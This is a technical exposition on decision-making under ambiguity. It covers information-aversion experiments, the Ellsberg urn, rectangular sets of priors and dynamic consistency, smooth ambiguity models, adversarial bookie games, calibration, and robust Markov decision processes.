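Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, tested with 115 subjects whether information can have a negative value. They described two urns identically. Each held 21 balls, of which five were green and marked 1, five were blue and marked 2, and eleven were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4. For each urn, subjects bet either on "1 or 2", which had a 10 in 21 chance of winning, or on "3 or 4", which had an 11 in 21 chance. On the first urn, a winning bet paid 10 euros and a losing bet paid 4 euros.

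For the second urn, the experimenters announced the colour of the drawn ball before the subjects bet, and added 0.50 euros to every payoff. The announcement makes the odds unknown. If the ball is green, for example, "3 or 4" wins only if the ball is marked 3, which could have any probability from 0 to 11/16. Subjects then chose which of their two bets to keep.

Of the 115 subjects, 61.7% gave up the bonus and kept the bet on the urn whose colour they hadn't heard. In separate choices, 39 subjects showed ambiguity aversion, and 76.9% of these gave up the bonus. This share was higher than among the rest, as the theory predicts, but 41 of the other 76 subjects also gave it up. Most of them were ambiguity-neutral and had no reason to do so in the maxmin model, so ambiguity aversion explains only part of the behaviour.

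Distrust of later choices is a poor explanation for these refusals. Subjects who gave up the bonus were not significantly more likely to be dynamically inconsistent (39.4% against 29.5%). The expected loss from switching is also smaller than the bonus. A risk-neutral agent that foresaw switching from "3 or 4" to "1 or 2" would lose a 1-in-21 chance of an extra 6 euros, worth about 0.29 euros, so it should accept a bonus of 0.50 euros. Kops and Pasichnichenko instead calculate the required bonus by working backwards from the worst case after the announcement, as Li does. An agent that thinks four to seven of the eleven balls are green then needs about 0.48 euros, even though it would bet on "3 or 4" with or without the announcement. If it thinks any number from 0 to 11 is possible, it needs about 1.27 euros.

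The subjects had already heard the colour when they chose which bet to keep. Kops and Pasichnichenko see it as a strength that people could experience both situations before comparing them. But by then one bet had known odds and the other didn't, so ordinary ambiguity aversion would lead to the same choice even in people who didn't mind being told the colour. The experiment doesn't establish that these subjects would have turned down the announcement if offered it beforehand. The published version, *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, attributes the negative value to information that makes hedging against ambiguity impossible. It reports that neither a wish to avoid complexity nor information of ambiguous reliability reproduces the results.

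## Rectangular sets of priors and recursive evaluation

Each prior links the probability of "not green" to the probability of blue given "not green". A fully updating agent abandons "blue or green" because the announcement breaks this link. Epstein and Schneider remove the conflict by changing the set of priors instead of the update rule. In a rectangular set, any belief the agent may hold about the next piece of news can be combined with any belief it may hold after hearing that news.

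### Combining parts of different priors

Suppose the agent will learn whether an event $E$ is true. Each prior then has three parts: the probability of $E$, the distribution if $E$ is true, and the distribution if it is false. A set $P$ is rectangular if the agent can take the three parts from any three members and always get another member:

$$p_0(E)\,p_1(\cdot \mid E) + p_0(E^c)\,p_2(\cdot \mid E^c) \in P \quad \text{for all } p_0, p_1, p_2 \in P.$$

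If all three parts come from the same prior, the formula gives that prior back. The condition therefore restricts the set only when the parts come from different priors, and it requires the set to contain all such combinations.

For longer information schedules, the same must hold at every time $t$ and in every state $\omega$. Let $P_t(\omega)$ be the agent's updated priors at that point, and let $P_t^{+1}(\omega)$ be its one-step-ahead beliefs, which are the probabilities those priors give to what it will learn at $t+1$. Epstein and Schneider's definition is

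$$P_t(\omega) = \left\{ \int p_{t+1}(\omega')\,dm(\omega') \;:\; m \in P_t^{+1}(\omega),\ p_{t+1}(\omega') \in P_{t+1}(\omega') \text{ for all } \omega' \right\}.$$

The modeller can also use this equation to build a set of priors, by choosing the one-step-ahead sets freely and then working backwards from the last date, combining each one-step belief with every possible choice of later beliefs. This produces exactly one rectangular set, which is the largest set with those one-step beliefs.

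Epstein and Schneider's simplest example is a random walk that moves up or down by one at each step. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of moving up is between 0.4 and 0.6 each time. A bet that the first two steps go in opposite directions is worth 0.4, because the chance of a reversal could be as low as 0.4 after either first step. A bet that they go in the same direction is also worth 0.4. Under the worst-case prior for the first bet, the walk tends to continue in the same direction, while under the worst-case prior for the second, it tends to turn back.

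The one-step beliefs may also depend on what has happened so far. In another example, a quantity $y$ drifts back towards zero, keeping on average a fraction $a$ of its value each period. The agent knows only that $a$ lies between two positive limits below one. If the agent benefits from high values of $y$, the worst case is a high $a$ when $y$ is negative and a low $a$ when it is positive. The agent therefore acts as if bad times last longer than good times.

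### The theorem and the recursion

Epstein and Schneider's 2003 theorem applies to an agent that follows the maxmin rule after every observation, satisfies consequentialism, ranks lotteries with known odds the same way at all times, and treats every event it might learn as possible. Such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of priors is rectangular and it applies Bayes' rule to every prior. Full Bayesian updating, which Pires derived from a different axiom, thus has a second justification, but only for rectangular sets.

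Such an agent can compute the value of a plan $h$ one step at a time:

$$V_t(h,\omega) = \min_{m \in P_t^{+1}(\omega)} E_m\big[u(h_t(\omega)) + \beta V_{t+1}(h)\big],$$

where $h_t$ is what the plan provides at time $t$ and $\beta$ is the weight on the next period relative to this one. At each step the agent needs only its beliefs about the next piece of news and the values it has already worked out for the situations that may follow.

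To see why the agent can minimise step by step, take a single payoff $f$ at the end and an announcement of whether $E$ is true. With a rectangular set, the worst case over complete priors is

$$\min_{p_0, p_1, p_2} \Big( p_0(E)\,E_{p_1}[f \mid E] + p_0(E^c)\,E_{p_2}[f \mid E^c] \Big).$$

Neither weight is negative, so lowering either conditional value can't raise the total. Nothing stops both from being at their lowest together, because $p_1$ and $p_2$ are chosen separately. The expression therefore equals

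$$\min_{p_0} \Big( p_0(E) \min_{p_1} E_{p_1}[f \mid E] + p_0(E^c) \min_{p_2} E_{p_2}[f \mid E^c] \Big).$$

For other sets of priors, the first expression can be larger if all three parts must come from the same prior. With a rectangular set, if every prior gives $E$ a positive probability, raising the value of a plan after $E$ and leaving the rest unchanged always raises the value of the whole plan. Bayes' rule guarantees the same for an agent with one prior.

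*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes dynamic consistency, which concerns the agent's whole ranking of options, from time consistency, which concerns only its best option. In general, neither implies the other. For any loss function, an agent that minimises its worst-case expected loss satisfies both if its set of priors is rectangular and every observation is possible.

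### The rectangular hull of the urn

The urn's set of priors is not rectangular for an agent that will hear whether the ball is green. In that set, the probability $n$ of "not green" ranges from 1/2 to 5/6, and the probability $r$ of red given "not green" ranges from 2/5 to 2/3, but each $n$ comes with only one $r$. The rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one, allows every pair:

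$$\{(nr,\ n(1-r),\ 1-n) : \tfrac{1}{2} \le n \le \tfrac{5}{6},\ \tfrac{2}{5} \le r \le \tfrac{2}{3}\}.$$

Its four corners correspond to the following urns with 90 balls.

| Chance of "not green" | Chance of red, given "not green" | Red balls | Blue balls | Green balls | In the original set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 30 | 15 | 45 | yes |
| 5/6 | 2/5 | 30 | 45 | 15 | yes |
| 1/2 | 2/5 | 18 | 27 | 45 | no |
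| 5/6 | 2/3 | 50 | 25 | 15 | no |

The last urn determines the new value of "blue or green". In that urn, "not green" is as likely as possible and blue is as unlikely as possible after that announcement, so the bet wins only 40 times in 90.

| Bet | Value under the original set | Value under the hull |
|---|---|---|
| "red or green" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "blue or green" | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| "red" | 1/3 | 1/5 |
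| "blue" | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The agent now chooses "red or green" from menu A and "red" from menu B. It makes the same choices after learning "not green", when red is worth 2/5 and blue 1/3, so it never abandons a plan and has no reason to accept the broker's offer to exchange "red or green" for "blue or green".

However, the agent no longer prefers known odds in menu A, and no other rectangular set would restore both of Ellsberg's choices under this schedule. The bets in each menu pay the same if the ball is green, so the step-by-step formula ranks them by their values after "not green". In both menus, those are the values of bets on red and blue, so the ranking is the same. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback.

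The update rule hardly matters for the hull. A maximum-likelihood agent keeps only the priors with $n = 5/6$, but these include every value of $r$ from 2/5 to 2/3, so its beliefs after "not green" are the same as under full updating. The Dempster-Shafer formula also gives the same lower probabilities, 2/5 for red and 1/3 for blue.

A rectangular set also prevents dilation. The lowest probability of an event beforehand is a weighted average of its lowest probabilities after each observation, so it can't be higher than all of them. Strict dilation would require it to be. In Walley's example of two fair tosses, the agent avoids dilation by giving up its knowledge that the second toss is fair. The rectangular hull freely combines the agent's possible beliefs after heads with those after tails, so a ticket that pays 1 if the second toss lands heads is worth 0 from the start, instead of 1/2.

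The same happens to Grünwald and Halpern's agent, which must predict $Y$ after seeing $X$. Using the hull, it would plan from the beginning to guess at random, and would still do so after seeing $X$. This makes the agent consistent, but always predicting 1 has a lower expected loss under every prior in its original set.

### A different set for each information schedule

Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent will learn and when. If the agent will be told whether the ball is red, the urn's original set is already rectangular, because every prior gives red a probability of 1/3. There is then only one belief about the announcement to combine with the possible beliefs about blue and green. The agent keeps both of Ellsberg's choices and is dynamically consistent. The hull for the green announcement, however, is not rectangular when the announcement is about red.

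This is easy to overlook in statistical models. A statistician may have a set of priors about an unknown parameter and a known rule for how the parameter generates data. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out that the joint set is rectangular if one learns the parameter first and the data second, but need not be if the data come first. Statisticians normally see the data first, yet the robust Bayesian literature often calls such sets rectangular without specifying an order.

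Games raise a related difficulty because players receive different information. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) constructs a game in which two players must have consistent beliefs about a third player's actions. If those beliefs are rectangular for one player's information, they need not be rectangular for the other's. Restricting beliefs in this way therefore can't ensure dynamic consistency in all games.

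The agent's attitude to free information depends on whether it rebuilds its set for each schedule. If it does, and nobody will tell it whether the ball is green, it uses the original set and chooses "blue or green", worth 2/3. If it expects to be told, it uses the hull and chooses "red or green", worth 1/2. It would therefore pay up to 1/6 not to hear the announcement, the same amount as the sophisticated agent that foresees abandoning its plan. Using the hull stops the agent from changing its plan, but the agent is still averse to information. Li's agent behaves the same way, since its formula is this recursion for a single announcement.

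This seems to contradict Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017). *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information* states that the recursive structure ensures that information never has negative value. The claim is right if the set of priors stays fixed. An agent that always used the hull for the green announcement would choose "red or green" with or without the announcement, so it would have no reason to avoid the announcement. But it would value "blue or green" at 4/9 even with no announcement, so it would also lose Ellsberg's preference in the ordinary one-off choice.

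An ambiguity-averse agent can't avoid rebuilding its set of priors by choosing one that works for every schedule. Riedel and colleagues cite Epstein and Le Breton, who showed in 1993 that an agent that remains dynamically consistent under every possible flow of information can't be sensitive to ambiguity.

### Whether the agent believes the added priors

The agent knows that the urn holds 30 red balls, so it seems strange that it should evaluate a bet as if there were 50. Epstein and Schneider reply by distinguishing the probability laws an agent thinks possible from the priors that represent its preferences. The second set also reflects how the agent reasons, including its use of backward induction. The agent can think that only urns with 30 red balls are possible, work out its one-step beliefs from those urns, and combine them backwards. The hull is then the smallest enlargement of its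 beliefs that allows this procedure.

Epstein and Schneider's own test case is a set of laws within a fixed distance of a reference law, as in Hansen and Sargent's work on robust control. Such a set isn't rectangular. Epstein and Schneider see no intuitive choice that replacing the set with its rectangular hull would reverse, though they admit they can't prove there is none.

In the urn example, the distinction removes the objection that the agent holds false beliefs, but the agent still makes choices that its beliefs can't justify. It would trade the bet on "blue or green" for a sure payoff of 1/2 because it values the bet at 4/9, even though the bet has a two-thirds chance of winning with every urn it thinks possible. If the extra priors are only a by-product of how the agent calculates, this trade is a reason to change the calculation.

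Bastianello and colleagues instead treat the added priors as opinions that deserve a hearing. They think of each prior as an expert and enlarge the panel with new experts, each of whom takes one member's forecast of the next announcement and other members' views of what would follow from each announcement. Two axioms lead to the rectangular hull:

- Coherence requires that the enlarged panel still agree on any comparison of a sure payoff with a bet on the announcement that the original panel agreed on, and on any comparison the original panel would agree on after the announcement.
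- Prudence requires that the enlarged panel never agree on a ranking that divided the original one. This means that all the original experts remain.

The hull is the largest panel that satisfies both. But Prudence doesn't preserve rankings on which the original experts already agreed. In Bastianello and colleagues' version of the urn, the number of blue balls can be anything from 0 to 60. The hull then contains a prior that makes red certain, so "blue or green" is worth 0, while "red" is worth 1/9. The agent prefers "red", even though every original expert considers "blue or green" twice as likely to win. Bastianello and colleagues attribute this reversal to the ambiguity the announcement creates. Avoiding a later change of mind in this way has a serious drawback, because the agent rejects its experts' unanimous advice before it has learned anything.

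One might hope to avoid the problem by choosing a rectangular set inside the original one. Riedel and colleagues show that for the urn this leaves only a single prior. Suppose the set contained two priors with different values of $b$, say $b$ and $b'$. Taking the chance of "not green" from the first prior and the conditional probabilities from the second would give red a probability of

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}+b\right)\frac{1/3}{1/3+b'},$$

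which equals 1/3 only if $b = b'$. A dynamically consistent agent that remains ambiguity-averse must therefore use some priors that contradict the information it was given.

Riedel and colleagues accept this, but limit how far the agent's priors may depart from the information. If the information consists of one exact distribution, the agent must use it. If one bet is at least as good as another under every distribution the information permits, the agent must rank it at least as high, but only when the next announcement settles both bets. Under these two conditions, a dynamically consistent agent's priors lie inside the rectangular hull. After any announcement, the agent holds only beliefs that it could have reached by updating one of the permitted distributions.

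The agent could instead take the hull of a smaller set of priors, for example by acting as if the urn held between 25 and 35 blue balls. "Blue or green" would then be worth 20/33, or about 0.61, much closer to its known chance of 2/3. Riedel and colleagues also point out that an agent that always treated information and its hull alike would be indifferent to how precise the information was. In the urn example, it would value being told that there are exactly 30 red balls no more than being told that the distribution is in the hull.

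Whether the objection matters therefore depends on the problem. If each step of the random walk has its own unknown influences, the agent already thinks the chance of moving up could be high at one step and low at the next. The rectangular set then contains no priors that the agent would reject. The urn is different because one unknown number of blue balls determines both how likely the announcement is and what it means. The same question arises in robust planning, where it is whether an adversary chooses once or at every step.

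### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Epstein and Schneider's theorem covers only maxmin agents. The smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji replaces the worst case with a weighted average. The agent gives each prior $p$ a weight $\pi(p)$ and values an act at

$$V(f) = \int \phi\big(E_p[u(f)]\big)\,d\pi(p),$$

where $\phi$ is an increasing function. If $\phi$ is concave, a prior that makes the act bad lowers the value by more than an equally weighted prior that makes it good by the same amount raises it. The agent is therefore averse to ambiguity without looking only at the worst prior.

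This agent can also abandon its plans. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2023) gives an example with a three-colour urn (green here replaces the paper's yellow). The number of blue balls can be anything from 0 to 60, with equal weights, the prize is 100 dollars, and $\phi(x) = \ln(1+x)$. Beforehand, the agent values "blue or green" at about 4.21 and "red or green" at about 4.17. If it learns "not green", applies Bayes' rule to each prior and keeps the weights unchanged, the values become 3.69 and 3.98, so it switches bets. It would pay a small amount beforehand not to be told whether the ball is green.

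Savochkin and colleagues ask when a smooth agent satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism for an announcement of whether $E$ is true. Assuming that $\phi$ is smooth and strictly concave and that at least two states remain possible after either announcement, along with a technical condition on the weights, they find only three cases:

- The agent knows the probability of $E$, so there is no ambiguity about the announcement.
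- No ambiguity remains after the announcement.
- The function $\phi$ is exponential, and the agent's ranking of bets within $E$, and within its complement, doesn't depend on how likely it thinks the announcement is.

Only the last case allows ambiguity at both stages. Its condition on the rankings resembles rectangularity, because it also separates the agent's beliefs about the next announcement from the beliefs it will hold afterwards. But a maxmin agent can always achieve consistency by enlarging its set of priors, whereas a smooth agent with another form of $\phi$ can have both properties only in the two simpler cases, whatever weights it uses.

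### What recursive evaluation implies about wealth

The exponential form gives the agent constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which means that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome doesn't change how much the agent dislikes ambiguity. Maxmin agents always have this property, because adding $k$ to the utility of every outcome adds $k$ to the worst expected utility.

Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that other agents who evaluate consumption over time recursively must also have constant absolute ambiguity aversion if they satisfy a standard monotonicity condition. This condition requires an agent to like one plan at least as much as another if it provides at least as good a stream of consumption in every state.

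One of their examples shows how the two requirements conflict. Two plans have the same uncertain later payoffs, but one adds a sure 1 today and the other a sure 10 next period. The agent gives next period a tenth of today's weight, so the plans are equally good in every state, and monotonicity requires the agent to be indifferent between them. A recursive agent adjusts only future payoffs for ambiguity, so the adjustment covers the 10 but not the 1. If the agent cares less about ambiguity when it is better off, the sure 10 makes it less averse to the ambiguity in the other payoffs. With $\phi(x) = \sqrt{x}$, it values the plan with the later payment at 1.0648 and the other at 1.0645. This small difference violates monotonicity, and an agent can avoid it only if sure payments leave its ambiguity aversion unchanged.

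Marinacci and colleagues also extend rectangularity to agents that don't use maxmin. Let $I_0(\xi)$ be the sure amount of lifetime utility that the agent considers as good as the uncertain amount $\xi$, and let $I_{+1}$ do the same for amounts that depend only on the next event. Their generalised rectangularity condition is

$$I_0(\xi) = \beta\, I_{+1}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} I_0(\xi^1)\right),$$

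where $\xi^1$ is the uncertainty that remains after each possible next event. The agent must reach the same value whether it evaluates the whole future at once or first replaces each continuation with its sure equivalent. For a maxmin agent the factors of $\beta$ cancel, and the condition is equivalent to ordinary rectangularity.

This restriction matters if people become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off. Marinacci and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Baillon and Placido in favour of models that allow such changes. They propose a weaker monotonicity condition that allows them too, under which the agent must prefer one plan to another only if the first is at least as good in every state and at every date. In the example, one plan is better today and the other next period, so the weaker condition doesn't require a tie. The agent can then be recursive and have decreasing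 ambiguity aversion, but it can no longer reduce each possible future to one total and rank plans by those totals alone.

The result concerns streams of consumption over long periods. In short problems like the urn, where the agent receives a single payoff at the end, Marinacci and colleagues find that recursive evaluation in general places no restriction on attitudes to uncertainty. Savochkin and colleagues' theorem does apply to such problems, but its restriction comes from also requiring the agent's preferences beforehand to have the smooth form.

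## Adversaries that choose once or at every step

An agent following the maxmin rule plans as if an opponent picked the distribution that is worst for the agent. Grünwald and Halpern model this opponent as a bookie who wins whatever the agent loses. In their game, the agent's best strategy can depend on whether the bookie picks the distribution before or after an observation.

### Two games against a bookie

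The agent will observe a variable $X$ and then choose an action, whose loss depends on a second variable $Y$. The first game has four steps:

1. The bookie picks a distribution from the set of priors.
2. That distribution generates $X$, and both players see it.
3. The agent acts.
4. The same distribution generates $Y$, given $X$.

In the second game, both players see $X$ first, and the bookie then picks any prior that allowed the observed value. The rest is the same.

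Grünwald and Halpern prove that each game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In the first game, the agent's equilibrium strategy is the plan with the best worst case before the observation. In the second, it is the action with the best worst case after full Bayesian updating. An agent that knows which game it is in has no reason to change its mind, but an agent that plans for the first game and then acts as if it were in the second becomes inconsistent.

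In the first game of the urn example, the bookie fixes the number of blue balls before the draw, and a bet on "blue or green" from menu A guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning. In the second game, he fixes the number after the agent hears "not green". Grünwald and Halpern let the agent randomise, so in this game it would toss a coin between red and blue and win half the time, whatever number he picks. Evaluated before the announcement, that plan is worth only 7/12. The first game describes the real urn better, because someone filled that urn before the draw.

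The two games also differ in what the agent can infer. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* has an example with two priors, which look like this with one choice of numbers:

| | $X=0, Y=0$ | $X=0, Y=1$ | $X=1, Y=0$ | $X=1, Y=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prior | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Second prior | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The agent must predict $Y$. In the first game, seeing $X=0$ is strong evidence that the bookie picked the first prior, so $Y$ is probably 1. Always predicting 1 is wrong only 18% of the time under either prior. In the second game, the bookie can respond to $X=0$ by picking the second prior, which would make $Y$ probably 0. The agent can do no better than guess, so it is wrong half the time.

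Full updating therefore makes sense when the observation can't reveal the opponent's choice. The second game gives another reason an agent might pay to avoid information, since the information may help the bookie more than it helps the agent.

### When to ignore an observation

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* gives a condition under which the best plan in the first game ignores $X$. For every distribution of $Y$ that the set allows, the set must also contain a prior with that distribution under which $X$ and $Y$ are independent. The bookie can then combine the least favourable distribution of $Y$ with independence, so no plan that uses $X$ can guarantee more than the best plan that ignores it.

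Grünwald and Halpern's earlier prediction problem, where $Y = 1$ has probability 2/3 and its relation to $X$ is unknown, meets this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the best plan in menu A also ignores the announcement, even though the announcement depends on the colour of the ball.

Sometimes ignoring the observation and updating on it both lead to suboptimal plans. One example is the Monty Hall problem, a game-show version of the three-prisoners puzzle. A car is hidden behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks a door. The host then opens a different door, revealing a goat, and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door, in this version for a small fee.

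- The best plan beforehand is always to switch, which finds the car two thirds of the time.
- A contestant who ignores which door the host opened gives each door a chance of 1/3, so she won't pay to switch.
- After full updating, the chance that the car is behind her first door lies between 0 and 1/2, and she switches about half the time.

The best plan can still be described by ordinary Bayesian updating on a single prior. If the set is convex, the equilibrium of the first game includes a prior in the set to which the agent's plan is a best response. This prior depends on the decision. For menu A in the urn, it can be any prior with $b$ between 1/3 and 1/2, and for menu B, any with $b$ between 1/6 and 1/3.

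Rectangularity removes the conflict between the games. The second game gives the agent the same information about $Y$ as the first game played with the rectangular hull. If the set is already rectangular, every strategy that is best after each observation is also best beforehand. The converse holds if every prior gives every observation positive probability. This result matches Epstein and Schneider's theorem, but concerns only the agent's best choice and a single observation.

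### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days for which she announced a 10% chance of rain. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* extends this to agents that announce sets of probabilities. Each set the agent might announce for $Y$ has a group of observations that would lead the agent to announce it. The update rule is calibrated if, for every such group, conditioning all the priors on the group gives back the announced set.

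Full updating can fail this test. In Walley's example of two fair tosses, the agent announces a range of 0 to 1 for the probability of heads on the second toss, however the first toss lands. Because it always announces this range, the second toss lands heads on half the occasions when it does so, under every prior. An agent that ignores the first toss announces exactly 1/2 and is calibrated.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If $Y$ always equals $X$ and the agent knows nothing else, it can ignore $X$, announce "anything from 0 to 1", and still be calibrated. Grünwald and Halpern therefore call a rule sharply calibrated if no other calibrated rule announces sets that are never larger and sometimes smaller. They prove two results for convex sets of priors:

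- Every sharply calibrated rule sorts the values of $X$ into groups and conditions only on which group occurred. Some grouping always works. Full updating puts each value in its own group, and ignoring $X$ puts them all in one.
- If the set is also rectangular, full updating is sharply calibrated.

In the urn example, full updating is calibrated even though the set isn't rectangular, because the agent announces different probabilities after "green" and "not green", but the agent still abandons its plan. In the Monty Hall problem with a fee, no grouping leads to the best plan. A calibrated agent can therefore choose badly by its own initial standard.

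### Robust Markov decision processes

The same question arises in planning over many steps. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$, and receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$. A policy $\pi$ specifies which action to take, or the probability of taking each one.

In a robust MDP, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities belong to an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. It looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

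$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} E_{\pi,P}\big[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots\big].$$

$R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that such problems are hard in general but tractable if the set is rectangular. This condition has two common versions.

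**State-action rectangularity** lets the adversary choose the transition probabilities separately for every pair of state and action. Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui studied such sets in 2005. **State rectangularity**, which Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem analysed in 2013, still lets it choose separately for every state, but one choice may affect several actions in that state. In symbols,

$$\mathcal{U} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{U}_{s,a} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{U} = \prod_{s} \mathcal{U}_{s}.$$

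The second condition is weaker, so every state-action rectangular set is also state rectangular. If the set is state rectangular, closed and convex, the best achievable value $v(s)$ from each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(s)} \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{U}_s} \sum_{a} \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} P_s(a,s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big].$$

This equation resembles Epstein and Schneider's recursion, with the next state serving as the next piece of news. An algorithm can compute $v$ by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

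The equation works because the adversary's problem has the same structure as the agent's. The agent can choose its actions in each state independently of the other states, and with a rectangular set, the adversary can choose transition probabilities in the same way. Grand-Clément shows that, for a fixed policy, finding the worst case means solving an ordinary MDP in which the adversary's "actions" are the members of $\mathcal{U}_s$.

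*Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) reports a result of Wiesemann and colleagues that randomising can help with state-rectangular sets but not with state-action rectangular ones. With a state-action rectangular set, the adversary can choose the worst probabilities for each action separately, so randomising between actions gives no protection. With a state-rectangular set, the adversary makes one choice for all the actions in a state, and a choice that hurts one action may help another.

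The urn can be modeled as an MDP in which the unknown number of blue balls determines the transition probabilities in two states. At the start, it determines how likely the ball is to be green, and after "not green" it determines how likely the ball is to be blue. The smallest state-rectangular set that contains these possibilities lets the adversary use 45 blue balls in the first state and 15 in the second, which is how the hull gave "blue or green" a value of 4/9.

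### Two presses of a button

A small example, adapted from one in Grand-Clément's notes, shows the value of making the adversary commit. A machine has two buttons, one that pays 1 and one that pays nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The agent presses twice and sees the result of the first press before choosing the second.

| What the adversary can do | First press | Second press | Total value |
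|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the wiring once | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Rewire before each press, without seeing the agent's choice | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Rewire after seeing each choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the wiring is fixed, the agent chooses the first button by tossing a coin. It learns from the result which button pays, so it is certain to win on the second press. If the adversary can rewire the machine between presses, the first result is useless, and the agent can only toss the coin again. If the adversary also sees which button the agent has chosen, it can make every press fail.

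Memory helps only against the committing adversary. The best policy against it depends on what happened at the first press, even though the machine is in the same state at both presses. Policies that ignore the past can guarantee at most 1, so an algorithm that searches only those policies would miss a third of the available value.

The gain disappears if the machine may also have a fault that makes each button pay with probability one half. The adversary can commit to the fault, and the first press then reveals nothing useful. Adding the fault and every other intermediate payout rate makes the set of transition probabilities convex, which is why the Bellman equation above needs convexity.

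This convexity differs from the convexity of the set of priors. Averaging the two fixed wirings gives a prior under which the agent doesn't know the wiring but can learn it, whereas under the faulty machine there is nothing to learn.

### Why shared unknowns make planning hard

A rectangular set often misrepresents what the agent knows. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives two common cases. A statistician who estimates all the transition probabilities from the same data may obtain a joint confidence region, in which a large error in one probability leaves less room for errors in the others. In medicine, a patient's genetic background may affect transitions between many health states at once. In both cases, the adversary can't choose transition probabilities separately for each state.

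Planning then leads to the same reversals as the urn. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent is equally likely to start in either of two states, and the average payoffs in both depend on the same unknown $p$, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. In the first state, the agent's best action earns $1-p$ on average. In the second, it can take 0 for certain or choose a gamble worth $2p-1$ on average.

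Before learning where it starts, the agent should plan to gamble half the time in the second state. This guarantees an expected reward of 1/4, because a high $p$ lowers its reward in the first state and raises it in the second. Once it learns that it is in the second state, however, it will take the certain 0, because the gamble's average reward could be as low as −1. If it had planned from the start to always take the 0, its guaranteed expected reward would have been only 0. So no single policy is best from every starting distribution, and an algorithm can't find the best plan by solving each state separately.

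Even evaluating one given policy can be computationally hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues in which a token moves around a network of $n$ points, starting at a point called home. The agent has no decisions to make and earns 1 whenever the token is at home. The adversary chooses the probabilities of moving along the network's links, but the probabilities of moving into each point must also add up to one, so it cannot choose the probabilities at each point independently.

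To keep the token away from home as long as possible, the adversary would choose a route that visits every point once before returning, which would reduce the agent's return to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The return can be this low only if the network contains such a route. Deciding whether one exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that finding the best policy is also strongly NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, even convex ones.

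Researchers have looked for uncertainty sets that allow some links between states but keep the problem tractable. In $r$-rectangular sets, several states can depend on the same unknown factors, as long as the factors vary independently. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines these with state-rectangular sets in a larger family that still works with dynamic programming. The patient example may not fit even an $r$-rectangular set, because genetic and other factors are often related.

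Other work gives up the Bellman equation. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that non-rectangular sets lack the contracting operators that make the usual algorithms converge. According to Wang and Si, Kumar and colleagues nevertheless found a family of linked sets for which they could evaluate a policy in polynomial time when a single budget limits the sum of the absolute errors. Li and colleagues developed gradient methods that can evaluate policies exactly for more general sets, but these methods require a lot of computation.

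### Learning which model the adversary chose

Wang and Si instead use the fact that a committed adversary can't change its choice. They judge a policy by its long-run average reward. Its regret is how much less it has earned than it would have at the best average reward for the true model. If expected regret grows more slowly than time for every model in the set, the average shortfall goes to zero, so the agent eventually does as well on average as if it had known the model.

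Wang and Si prove that any such learning policy is optimal in the worst case, whether or not the set is rectangular. No policy can guarantee more than the best average reward in the least favourable model, and the learning policy guarantees that much. These policies exist only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Wang and Si therefore assume weak communication, which roughly means that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. They show that some condition of this kind is needed by constructing a set of models without one, for which every policy's regret grows in proportion to time.

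Long-run averages can hide heavy early losses. A typical learning algorithm keeps exploring, so its total shortfall from the worst-case average can grow without limit even as the average shortfall approaches zero. Wang and Si propose a policy that starts each period by acting as if the worst-case model were true, while statistically testing that model. If the test rejects the model, the policy switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the period. They prove that its expected total reward never falls more than a fixed amount below the worst-case average.

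These results show that an agent can be cautious about the model and still learn it, provided the model stays fixed and mistakes are reversible. The theorems establish what is achievable, but finding the worst-case model remains computationally difficult.

Rectangular sets usually reduce the need for memory but don't always remove it. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) shows that an agent with a limit on expected costs can ignore most of its history if it adds a record of costs to the state. Wang and Si cite a result by Grand-Clément and Vieille that nearly optimal policies for very patient agents may need the full history when the sets are state-rectangular.

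### When the agent can't see the state

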